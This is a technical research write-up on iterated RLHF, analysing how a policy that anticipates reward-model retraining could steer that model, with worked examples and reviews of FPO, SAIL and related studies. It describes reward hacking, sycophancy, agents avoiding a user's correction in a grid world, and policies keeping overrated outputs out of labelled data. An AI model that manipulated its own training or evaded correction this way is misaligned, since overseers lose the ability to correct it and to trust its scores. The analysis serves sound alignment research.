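On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, look-ahead made the generator exploit its scorer, the discriminator, less. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced about 31 kinds of image without look-ahead and about 327 with ten steps of it. When the discriminator was half the generator's size, the generator produced 628 kinds without look-ahead and 817 with ten steps, but one step gave no clear benefit.

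But the generator and discriminator play a zero-sum game, optimising the same function in opposite directions, and this limits what looking ahead can add. Once the discriminator reaches its optimum, a small change in its parameters leaves that function unchanged, so the generator gains nothing by steering them. Metz and colleagues point out that the extra gradient term therefore vanishes as $K$ goes to infinity. The same argument doesn't apply to a reward model, because it minimises prediction error while the policy maximises scores. Where the error is lowest, a small change in parameters can still raise the scores, so the parameter-steering term that Gauthier and colleagues derive need not vanish.

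The labels come from outside the game. If the labeller's judgements stay fixed, neither player can change which label an output gets, and this limits what a shaper can teach. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes uninfluenceable learning processes from riggable ones, using the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. If both parents would give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking only reveals a fact. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

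A reward model with enough capacity and data from every kind of output would resemble the first case, since it would learn the same labels whatever the policy did. A real one learns from a limited sample, and the policy determines much of that sample. It lies somewhere between the two cases. (The labels stop being external if labellers have their own aims. Cai and colleagues describe games in which people misreport their preferences to influence the final model.)

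The policy also has much less information than most shapers, which could observe their opponent's moves. A language model in ordinary training doesn't observe the reward model's parameters, and its input usually doesn't include the scores it receives. The training algorithm uses those scores to adjust the policy's weights, so any trace of earlier reward models has to be in the weights. The mapping still holds because the meta-game allows for hidden parameters, but the shaper's task is harder.

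In RLHF, a standard algorithm such as PPO takes the place of the meta-policy that would do the shaping, and nobody has trained that algorithm over many reward-model histories. A fixed policy could still act as a shaper, as in the Good Shepherd method, if its outputs happened to change the reward model in a way that earned the policy more reward.

Scores from different reward models can't simply be added up like payoffs in a game, because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry formula. A new reward model could score every output ten points higher than the old one and still match it on every comparison, so the policy's total would rise even though its outputs hadn't improved. For the sum to be meaningful, the scores need a common zero, such as the average score of a fixed set of reference answers.

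### Which scores count

Whether shaping pays depends on the return. Let $S(\theta, \phi)$ be the average score that reward model $\phi$ gives policy $\theta$, and let $Q(\theta)$ be the true quality of the policy's outputs. Leaving out the KL penalty, four possible returns are:

| Return | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sum of scores | $\sum_{k} S(\theta_k, \phi_k)$ |
| Forecast with the current reward model | $\sum_{j \ge k} S(\theta_j, \phi_k)$ |
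| Last reward model's score | $S(\theta_K, \phi_K)$ |
| True quality | $\sum_{k} Q(\theta_k)$ |

The sum of scores corresponds to M-FOS's return, and it can make a temporary loss worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes his preferences, and he rates each later one at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system gets a higher total score by changing him. Carroll and colleagues also consider environments with two possible reward functions and an irreversible, deterministic switch between them. They prove that a long enough horizon makes the switch optimal if the best average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

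Using the current reward model to score forecast outcomes removes this incentive. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in a grid world where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes them, and the agent can alter it by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises the sum of its rewards sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and ignores how future changes to it will affect its own later behaviour, doesn't avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. If the agent does take those later changes into account, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because it would stop collecting them once corrected.

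The standard RLHF loop, which treats the reward model as fixed within a round, is closest to the agent that gets corrected.

When only the last reward model's score counts, early losses don't matter. Carroll and colleagues consider a related return, which regrades the whole history with the final reward function. Under it, changing Bob increases the return even with a horizon of one step. Armstrong and colleagues also judge the agent by the reward function it ends up with. In their example, the banker's reward function gives 10 points and the doctor's gives 1. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 2 points under either function. The child still prefers to ask her, because 10 − 2 is more than 1.

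If a policy's return is true quality, a high score doesn't by itself increase that return. The policy might still try to influence the reward model, since later policies will learn from the model's scores, but it would aim to make those scores more accurate. Developers can't train on this return directly, because they use a reward model where they can't measure quality well enough.

### A style that scores too low

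A small example shows when foresight changes the policy's choice. Suppose that plain answers always score 0.5. Answers in a certain style score $w$, and each round in which the policy uses the style moves $w$ halfway towards the label that the labeller gives it. If the policy doesn't use the style, $w$ stays where it is. After $n$ rounds of use, with initial score $w_0$ and label $\ell$,

$$w_n = \ell - \frac{\ell - w_0}{2^n}.$$

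Suppose the reward model initially undervalues the style, scoring it 0.3 when its label is 0.9. The reward model learns the label only if the policy uses the style.

| Round of use | Style's score | Gain over a plain answer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.825 | +0.325 | +0.475 |
| 5 | 0.8625 | +0.3625 | +0.8375 |

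A policy that considers only the current score rejects the style. So does a policy that looks one update ahead, because its total is −0.1. A policy that looks two updates ahead gets a total of +0.15 and accepts the style. Shaping a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma follows the same pattern.

A reward model that learns more slowly requires a longer shaping horizon. If each round moves $w$ a tenth of the way to the label, the style needs four rounds of use to overtake plain answers, and the total gain turns positive only in the tenth round. Pooling old comparisons can slow a reward model, so a policy might have to look many updates ahead even in a simple case.

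The other returns lead to different choices. The current reward model predicts a loss of 0.2 in every round, so the style is not worth using at any horizon. If only the last reward model's score counts, one preparatory round is enough to make the style worthwhile, because it then scores 0.6 and the initial loss is not counted. In this example, shaping harms true quality only if the labeller is wrong. If the style is worth 0.9, using it improves every answer by 0.4, and the policy has corrected an error in the reward model. If it is worth only 0.2, five rounds of use lose 1.5 points of quality while the recorded scores show a gain of 0.8375.

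The policy can discover the style without foresight. If it uses the style for one round by chance, the score rises to 0.6, and from then on a policy that only follows current scores will prefer it. Foresight makes the policy start sooner. Chance is less reliable when the reward model learns slowly, because the policy would have to use the style in four separate rounds before it would prefer it, while training against a score of 0.3 makes the style rarer.

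Research on bandit problems covers this situation. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, study options whose payoffs change each time the learner picks them. In one of their simulations, an option started low but eventually became the best. A greedy learner and four standard algorithms, including ones designed for changing payoffs, all spent too long on the option that looked better at first.

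Their own algorithm tries each option at least twice and extends any recent improvement in a straight line, up to the maximum of 1. In the example, two tries give scores of 0.3 and 0.6, so the algorithm forecasts 0.9 and then 1, and keeps using the style. Lindner and colleagues proved that, without noise, the algorithm's average shortfall per round compared with the best plan approaches zero as the horizon grows. A learner can therefore find such options through systematic exploration, without a model of how the payoffs change.

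Planning the best course from the start requires more knowledge. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) shows that when payoffs never fall with use, the best plan is to pick one option and stay with it, but finding that option requires knowing the full payoff curve in advance. Here, the policy would have to know that the label is 0.9 when the reward model's score is 0.3. A shaper trained as in M-FOS could learn this from earlier histories. A policy with only one history would have to explore or already know the labeller's tastes.

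### A style that scores too high

Now suppose the style's score starts at 1.0 and its label is 0.2, so the reward model overvalues it, as in the usual picture of reward hacking. The first use gains 0.5 over a plain answer. The score then falls to 0.6, so the second use gains 0.1. After that the score is 0.4, and the policy does better with plain answers. A greedy policy uses the style twice and then stops, for a total gain of 0.6, and a policy that plans ahead can't gain more.

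This holds more generally when each option's payoff depends only on its own use. According to *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018), taking the highest current payoff in every round is optimal if payoffs can only fall with use. The same rule is optimal when payoffs rise over time regardless of what the learner does, as *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) notes. Scores would rise this way if the reward model learned about an undervalued style from other people's writing. In these simple settings, planning ahead increases the total score only when the policy's own use of an output raises that output's future score.

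The result changes if only the last reward model's score counts. A greedy policy exploits the error in the first two rounds, which leaves none to exploit in the final round. A policy with foresight gives plain answers until the final round, so labellers never see the style and the error stays out of the training data. This lets the policy score 1.0 in the final round, a gain of 0.5.

Foresight can also discourage exploitation if producing one output lowers the scores of others. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait earns more immediately but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon doesn't. A reward model could react similarly if low labels for the style also lowered its scores for related answers.

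The policy gains in two rounds of the example because it collects its scores before the reward model has learned the labels. If retraining finished before the scores counted, as in Gauthier and colleagues' formula, the style would score 0.2 from the first round and lose 0.3 each time, so the policy would never gain by exploiting the error. A style with a label of 0.9 would gain 0.4 from the first round, with no early loss. In this example the style has its own score, which full retraining sets to the label no matter how often the policy uses the style. Most reward models share parameters across outputs, so their scores can depend on the mix of outputs in their training data even after full retraining.

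## What happens when a policy takes the reward model's next update into account?

Retraining a reward model reduces how much a policy exploits it, even when the policy optimises only its current scores. To measure this, Wolf and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps in each of the four rounds of their experiment, under a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). Every 300 steps, they scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the 7-billion-parameter labeller. A policy is overoptimising when the reward model's scores keep rising while the labeller's fall.

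In the first round, the labeller's average score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive average beyond that point. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

Retraining the reward model helped most when it trained on the comparisons from every round so far, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A sample of constant size from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so the advantage of keeping everything probably comes mostly from having more data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched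 keeping all the data.

Retraining the reward model did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy, the labeller's average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's outputs had become less varied, which left it little to improve on. Starting each round partway between the previous policy and that policy's starting point gave steady gains but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable.

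Wolf and colleagues also describe a state in which such a loop could settle, called performative stability, where retraining the reward model on the outputs of a policy optimised against it leaves the reward model unchanged. The theory guarantees that repeated retraining reaches this state only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition. Even a stable reward model is as accurate as possible only on the outputs that the policy writes, and those outputs may be poor.

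### A loop that settles on worse answers

In a simple example, a reward model has a single weight $w$ and scores an answer at $w$ times its length. Short answers have length 1 and should score 1, while long answers have length 2 and should score 0.5. While $w$ is positive, a long answer scores twice as much as a short one, so a policy that follows current scores writes long answers more and more often until it writes only those.

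Retraining then sets $w$ to 0.25. Long answers score 0.5, as they should, and short ones score 0.25. Further retraining changes nothing, because the reward model makes no errors on the policy's outputs. If the policy wrote only short answers, retraining would set $w$ to 1 and the policy would score 1. In this example, a policy that takes retraining into account earns a higher score by writing better answers.

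Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of the short-sighted policy. The policy exploits errors in the reward model, and the data it produces can reinforce those errors. As a remedy, they propose adding the effect of retraining to the policy's objective.

### The parameter-steering term

In their leader-follower game, the policy maximises $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, its average score minus the KL penalty after the reward model has retrained to the minimum of its error $L$. Changing $\theta$ affects $F$ directly and through the retrained parameters $\phi^*$, so the chain rule gives two terms:

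$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which PPO estimates while treating the reward model as fixed. The other is the parameter-steering term. To calculate it, Gauthier and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\phi$ is zero at the minimum. This stays true as $\theta$ changes, so the derivative of that gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

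$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L$$

Solving for $d\phi^*/d\theta$ and substituting gives the total gradient:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$$

LOLA's correction has the same form, with $V^1 = J$, $V^2 = -L$ and the step size $\eta$ in place of $H^{-1}$. LOLA's opponent takes one gradient step, whereas this reward model trains until its loss reaches a minimum.

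The formula requires $L$ to be strongly convex in $\phi$, which means it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. The reward model therefore has exactly one best response to each policy, whatever its earlier training.

### Influence functions and the effective reward

An influence function measures how a trained model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. If $\ell(x, y; \phi)$ is the reward model's error on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the influence of that answer is

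$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

A policy changes the reward model's training data by making some answers more common and others rarer. Gauthier and colleagues show that the reward model's response is the sum of these changes, each weighted by the answer's influence:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{I}(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

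This has the same form as a policy gradient, with influence in place of reward. The two parts of the total gradient therefore combine into an ordinary policy gradient, still with the KL penalty, on an effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \bar g^{\top} \mathcal{I}(x,y), \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_{\phi^*}(x,y)\big]$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in the reward model's parameters that raises the policy's average score fastest. An answer gets a bonus if training the reward model on it moves the parameters in that direction, and a penalty if it moves them the opposite way.

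In the small-scale simulations that Gauthier and colleagues ran, the reward model learns from numerical labels $U(x,y)$ by minimising half the squared error. With this error, the correction becomes

$$\bar g^{\top} \mathcal{I}(x,y) = -\big(r_{\phi^*}(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\; \bar g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\phi r_{\phi^*}(x,y).$$

The factor in brackets is the amount by which the reward model overestimates the answer, so the correction is zero for any answer the reward model scores correctly. The policy can therefore steer the reward model in this way only through the reward model's remaining errors.

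In the example with one weight, suppose that the policy writes short and long answers equally often. Retraining gives $w = 0.4$, and the formula gives these values:

| | Label | Score | Correction | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answer** | 1 | 0.4 | +0.36 | 0.76 |
| **Long answer** | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.36 | 0.44 |

The ordinary gradient pushes the policy towards long answers, while the total gradient pushes it towards short ones. The total gradient still pushes towards short answers close to the point where the short-sighted loop settles. If the policy writes almost only long answers, the effective reward is about 0.63 for a short answer and 0.5 for a long one.

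### When foresight helps and when it doesn't

Foresight helped in this example because the labels were correct. Now suppose that the labeller gives long answers a label of 3, although they are still worth only 0.5. With equal numbers of each, $w$ becomes 1.4:

| | Label | Score | Correction | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answer** | 1 | 1.4 | −0.24 | 1.16 |
| **Long answer** | 3 | 2.8 | +0.24 | 3.04 |

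Long answers already scored 1.4 points higher than short ones, and the correction increased the gap to 1.88. The reward model hasn't fully learned the labeller's bias, so the policy can raise its future score by supplying more examples of that bias. The correction depends on the difference between score and label, so a mistaken label has the same effect as a correct one.

Gauthier and colleagues don't analyse this case, because they take $U$ to be the true value of an answer. They prove the formulas for the total gradient and the effective reward under their assumptions, but give no general proof that a policy with foresight ends up better aligned, saying only that their framework suggests it can. The possibility that foresight reinforces a labeller's bias is an inference from their formula.

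They call the optimal policy self-correcting, but also note that an output gets a bonus if it pushes the reward model towards overestimating that output's reward. In an appendix, they describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model in this way.

Even with correct labels, the exact correction can favour the wrong answers, because training on one answer also changes the scores of others. Suppose a reward model scores confident answers at $2w$ and hedged ones at $-w$, and their correct labels are 1 and 0. Training on equal numbers of each sets $w$ to 0.4, so confident answers score 0.8 and hedged ones −0.4. Both scores are too low, the hedged one by more. Yet the correction subtracts 0.08 from the score of hedged answers and adds 0.08 to that of confident ones, because more hedged answers in the training data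 would lower $w$, and with this mix of answers a lower $w$ reduces the policy's average score.

A policy might also influence the labels used to train the reward model. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, retrain a reward model once without collecting new human judgements. In one version, the policy writes ten answers to an instruction, and an algorithm groups them by meaning. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the answers, one of its answers becomes the preferred one in a new comparison. This version raised the simulated win rate against a reference model to 50.2%, from 46.8% with PPO. But an answer can become preferred just because the policy gives it often, so a policy with foresight could gain by repeating the same mistake.

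### From the exact term to a usable correction

Gauthier and colleagues call their method foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). It adds the correction to the policy's objective, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$. Calculating $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a large network, so they replace it with the identity matrix. They also replace $\bar g$ with the gradient of the answer's own score, and use the reward model's current parameters instead of its fully trained response. With squared error, the relaxed correction is

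$$\tilde R(x,y) = -\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\, \lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) \rVert^2 .$$

The squared norm is never negative, so this version always penalises overestimated answers and favours underestimated ones. This holds because it leaves out each answer's effect on the scores of other answers. That effect caused the wrong correction in the example with hedged answers.

Adding this correction to the score amounts to mixing the score with the label. If $c = \gamma \lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi \rVert^2$, the policy's reward becomes

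$$r_\phi - c\,(r_\phi - U) = (1-c)\, r_\phi + c\, U .$$

When $c = 1$, the policy trains directly on the labels. An improvement with relaxed FPO could therefore come from the extra label information rather than from foresight.

The lookahead version avoids this by using two successive versions of the reward model. If the reward model overestimated an answer, a gradient step on that answer lowers its score, so the change $r_{\phi_t} - r_{\phi_{t-1}}$ gives the direction of the error without a new label. This reasoning is exact only for a small step on the same answer, but Gauthier and colleagues apply it to newly written answers.

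For pairwise comparisons, the error is the reward model's overconfidence, which is the probability it gives to the policy's answer beating a reference answer minus the probability the labeller gives. The relaxed version uses a probability supplied by the labeller, while the lookahead version estimates the error from the last change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

### Tests with small reward models

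In the main small-scale test, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space instead of writing text. The true value of a point had a single sharp peak of height 10, and the reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on a rolling set of 50 points, five of them new. The standard policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. The policy with relaxed FPO reached the peak, with similar results across five random seeds. However, its correction used the true values, which gave it information about the peak's location that the standard policy lacked.

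Changing the reward model also helped, even when the policy had no foresight. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. This fits the formula, since a reward model that can represent the true values leaves fewer errors for the policy to steer. Enlarging the rolling set from 1 to 500 points did not help consistently, but keeping every point let the standard policy get close to the peak. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results with language models by keeping all the comparisons.

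With a linear reward model, short-sighted training can get stuck. Gauthier and colleagues suppose that a point $y$ scores $w^\top y$, minus a penalty that grows with its distance from the origin. The policy's best choice then always lies in the direction of the weights $w$. The reward model is trained only on points in that direction, so each update lengthens or shortens $w$ without turning it. They prove that, under some conditions on the step size and starting point, the policy converges to a point beyond the best one on this line. If the true peak lies off the line, the policy never reaches it.

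### The test with language models

In the language-model experiment, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. A frozen copy of the same model served as the labeller and wrote a reference answer to each of 500 prompts. The policy wrote eight candidate answers of up to 32 tokens, and the training program selected the one with the highest score, including any correction. The reward model then trained on the labeller's comparison of this answer with the reference, and the policy trained to make the selected answer more likely.

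Gauthier and colleagues tested the finished policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers in pairs without being told which policy produced each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
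| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

Relaxed FPO had the larger gain, but it also used more labels. It compared all eight candidates with the reference, for 4,000 comparisons in total, while the standard method used 500. Gauthier and colleagues didn't include a standard policy with the same number of labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from foresight and how much from the extra labels.

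Lookahead FPO used no extra labels, so its result is the better evidence for foresight, but the effect is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, so the p-value doesn't account for variation between runs. The estimate behind the correction worked well, matching the sign of the reward model's actual error for about 93% of candidates. The correction changed the selected answer in 224 of the 500 rounds.

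The simulated labeller also makes the results harder to interpret. It rated each answer by the probability the frozen model assigned to its text, and that model was also the policy's starting point. Relaxed FPO therefore pulled the policy back towards its original behaviour, much as a stronger KL penalty would. This may have protected the policy's truthfulness, but the experiment didn't compare any of the trained policies with the original model.

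Some of the gain may also come from refusals. In the published examples, relaxed FPO responds that it can't provide information about vaccines that permanently modify DNA, while the standard policy correctly answers that no common vaccine does this. The judge's instructions were to penalise confident false statements, which favours a refusal over a wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, all three policies scored about 49%.

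Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable in this experiment, so the policy could change how the reward model weighted its existing features but not the features themselves. A policy would have much more influence over a reward model that retrains in full. Training only the last layer also makes the pairwise prediction error convex, so this reward model fits the theory more closely than most do.

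The small neural network in the ten-dimensional test didn't satisfy the theory's convexity assumption. Gauthier and colleagues checked its error surface at 81 points during training and found that it curved downwards in at least one direction at every point. Corrections calculated with and without $H^{-1}$ still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions). This supports leaving out $H^{-1}$ in that network, but it doesn't restore the guarantee of a single best response.

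### Who leads and who follows

The leader's objective includes the follower's response, so the choice of leader determines which player anticipates the other. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers either a policy or the learned model of its environment as the leader. It recommends that the leader learn slowly and the follower quickly, so that the follower stays close to its best response.

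The policy is the leader in STA-RLHF (2024), as it is in FPO. According to Gauthier and colleagues, STA-RLHF solves the game with nested gradient updates, without working out the effective reward.

In *PARL* (2023), by contrast, the reward model leads, and its objective accounts for how the policy will respond. Gauthier and colleagues place *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) in the same group.

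The reward model also leads in the method of Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*. It minimises its prediction error on the answers that a policy would write after training against it. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a given reward has a known formula, which can be turned around to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

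The term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the reward model compares two answers. Substituting the formula removes the separate reward model and leaves a single objective for the policy:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y_w, y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

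The gradient has one part that improves predictions for the current pairs and another that changes which pairs the policy generates. The second part also steers, but towards accurate prediction. It doesn't directly reward high scores, though it could favour pairs whose outcome is easy to predict. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that gradient ascent on a version of the objective with an added KL penalty converges to the best solution under certain conditions.

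In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies. The leader writes an answer and the follower tries to improve on it, so the leader has no reward model to influence.

Two other methods address errors in the labels, which foresight alone can make worse. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the policy move first, against the worst distribution of preferences within a set distance of the observed one. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains the SAIL objective against the worst labeller within a set distance of the assumed one. This protects against a labeller's bias only if the bias is smaller than the chosen distance.

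## What limits the gain from shaping a reward model for longer?

Shaping for longer helps only if an early update still matters many updates later. This can happen in the matrix games because each of the opponent's updates starts from the policy produced by the previous one. A reward model may retain much less of the effect of earlier updates, and how much it retains depends on its developers' choices.

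### How much of the past survives retraining

In the game that Gauthier and colleagues analyse, the reward model always retrains to its single best response. The reward model in round $k$ then depends only on the policy in round $k$, and the scores over a trial add up to

$$\sum_k S(\theta_k, \phi^*(\theta_k)).$$

Each term contains only one policy, so the best plan for 100 rounds is to use the best single-round policy 100 times. Looking further ahead adds nothing because there is no trajectory left to exploit.

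In iterated RLHF, though, the policy usually trains against a reward model fitted to the previous policy's outputs, so the terms become $S(\theta_k, \phi^*(\theta_{k-1}))$. The policy can exploit even this one round of memory. For example, the reward model described earlier scores an answer at $w$ times its length. Short answers have length 1 and a label of 1, and long answers have length 2 and a label of 0.5. The table shows how the score depends on what the policy wrote in the previous round.

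| | Short answers now | Long answers now |
|---|---|---|
| **Short answers last round** ($w = 1$) | 1 | 2 |
| **Long answers last round** ($w = 0.25$) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A policy that follows current scores always writes long answers and earns 0.5 per round. Writing only short answers earns 1. Alternating between the two earns 2 and 0.25 in turn, an average of 1.125, although the answers are worth only 0.75 on average. A longer plan can't raise the average, because the reward model's memory covers only one round and every long plan is made up of the four moves in the table.

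Partial retraining gives the reward model a longer memory. Suppose it starts each round from its previous weights, which is called a warm start, and takes $n$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$. Near a minimum with curvature $\mu$, each step removes a fraction $\alpha\mu$ of the remaining distance, so the share of the starting point that survives the round is

$$\rho = (1 - \alpha\mu)^n .$$

If $\alpha\mu = 0.01$, 37% of an early push remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. As long as the later data stay the same, the push shrinks by the factor $\rho$ every round, and its effects over all rounds add up to $1/(1-\rho)$ times the initial one, which is 1.6 times for $\rho = 0.37$ and 10 times for $\rho = 0.9$. More of a shaper's early push therefore carries over into later rounds when the reward model takes only a few steps per round.

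This calculation assumes that training approaches the same minimum wherever it starts. (Lu and colleagues' convergence result for cheap talk likewise covers only learners that are guaranteed to reach an optimum.) A large neural network can arrive at different solutions, and its starting point can affect the result even when training runs to completion. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained one image classifier on half of a dataset until it converged and then on all of it, and compared it with another trained on all the data from a random start.

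Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one classified 51.7% of new images correctly, against 56.2% for the one trained from scratch. Logistic regression, whose error surface is convex, showed little difference (39.6% against 40.5%). Even a few passes over the first half of the data lowered the network's later accuracy on new images. Some learning rates and batch sizes avoided this, but the network then kept little of its earlier weights, and training took about as long as it did from scratch. Ash and Adams closed the gap with less computation by shrinking the old weights towards zero and adding a little noise before each new round of training.

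The two halves of the dataset were random samples, so the experiments show that a network's history affects it, but not that someone could choose the history to push the network in a particular direction.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses warm starts with very little training per round. At every step of the policy's training, it updates the reward model from its previous weights, using only the current batch. Each update compares a right answer from the policy, accepted by a rule-based checker, with a wrong answer that another language model produces by rewriting the right one. The policy's own mistakes never enter the data, so the policy can influence the reward model only through the right answers it produces.

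How the policy formats its answers also affects what the reward model learns from. On a benchmark, 96% of the answers that the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats.

When comparisons are pooled across rounds, early ones also keep influencing later training. If every round adds the same amount of data, the first round's comparisons make up $1/k$ of the pool in round $k$. These shares add up to 2.1 over four rounds and 5.2 over 100, so the first round's total influence keeps growing, but slowly. A rolling set eventually drops every comparison. In Gauthier and colleagues' small-scale test, each point stayed in the set for ten rounds.

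Pooling also changes how a policy can exploit the one-weight reward model. Alternating no longer works, because $w$ settles near 0.4 and the policy averages only 0.6. But a policy can write short answers for 75 rounds, which keeps $w$ at 1, and then long answers for 25 rounds, which the pool is slow to reflect. This earns about 1.12 per round, almost the same as alternating without a pool. The policy has to forgo a higher immediate score for much longer, though, since long answers would score twice as much as short ones in each of the first 75 rounds.

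Wolf and colleagues found that keeping all the comparisons worked best against overoptimisation, but it would also give a shaper the longest memory to work with.

### Can the policy change what the labels teach?

Armstrong and colleagues describe reward learning as a process $\rho$ that turns a history $h$ of actions and observations into probabilities for candidate reward functions $R$. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the history matters only as evidence about those facts:

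$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment, $\xi$ gives the prior probability of each one, and $\eta$ gives the probabilities of the reward functions in that environment. This holds for the child seeking career advice if both parents would always give the same answer.

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between banker and doctor. Both parents are equally likely to say banker, so the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice still decides the career. The process is riggable if the child knows which parent will say banker and which will say doctor, because it can then also change the expected reward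 function.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

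The one-weight reward model is riggable even though its labels are correct. No value of $w$ fits both labels, so the policy's choice of answers determines which errors remain.

Armstrong and colleagues tested their definitions in a small grid world with agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Money was worth 10 under the banker's reward function, a stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor's, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent took its reward function from the first parent it asked, or used the average of the two reward functions if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent always used the mother's answer, which also counted as correct. It didn't need to visit her if that answer was certain in advance.

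| Parents' answers | Standard agent's estimated reward | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer from both, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was sure to say banker, the standard agent still asked her, because her answer counted only once it was in the history. When both parents would say doctor, it asked neither and took the money, because half of the banker's reward was worth more to it than all of the doctor's. Avoiding the parents in this way resembles a policy that keeps an overrated style out of the labelled data. When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer.

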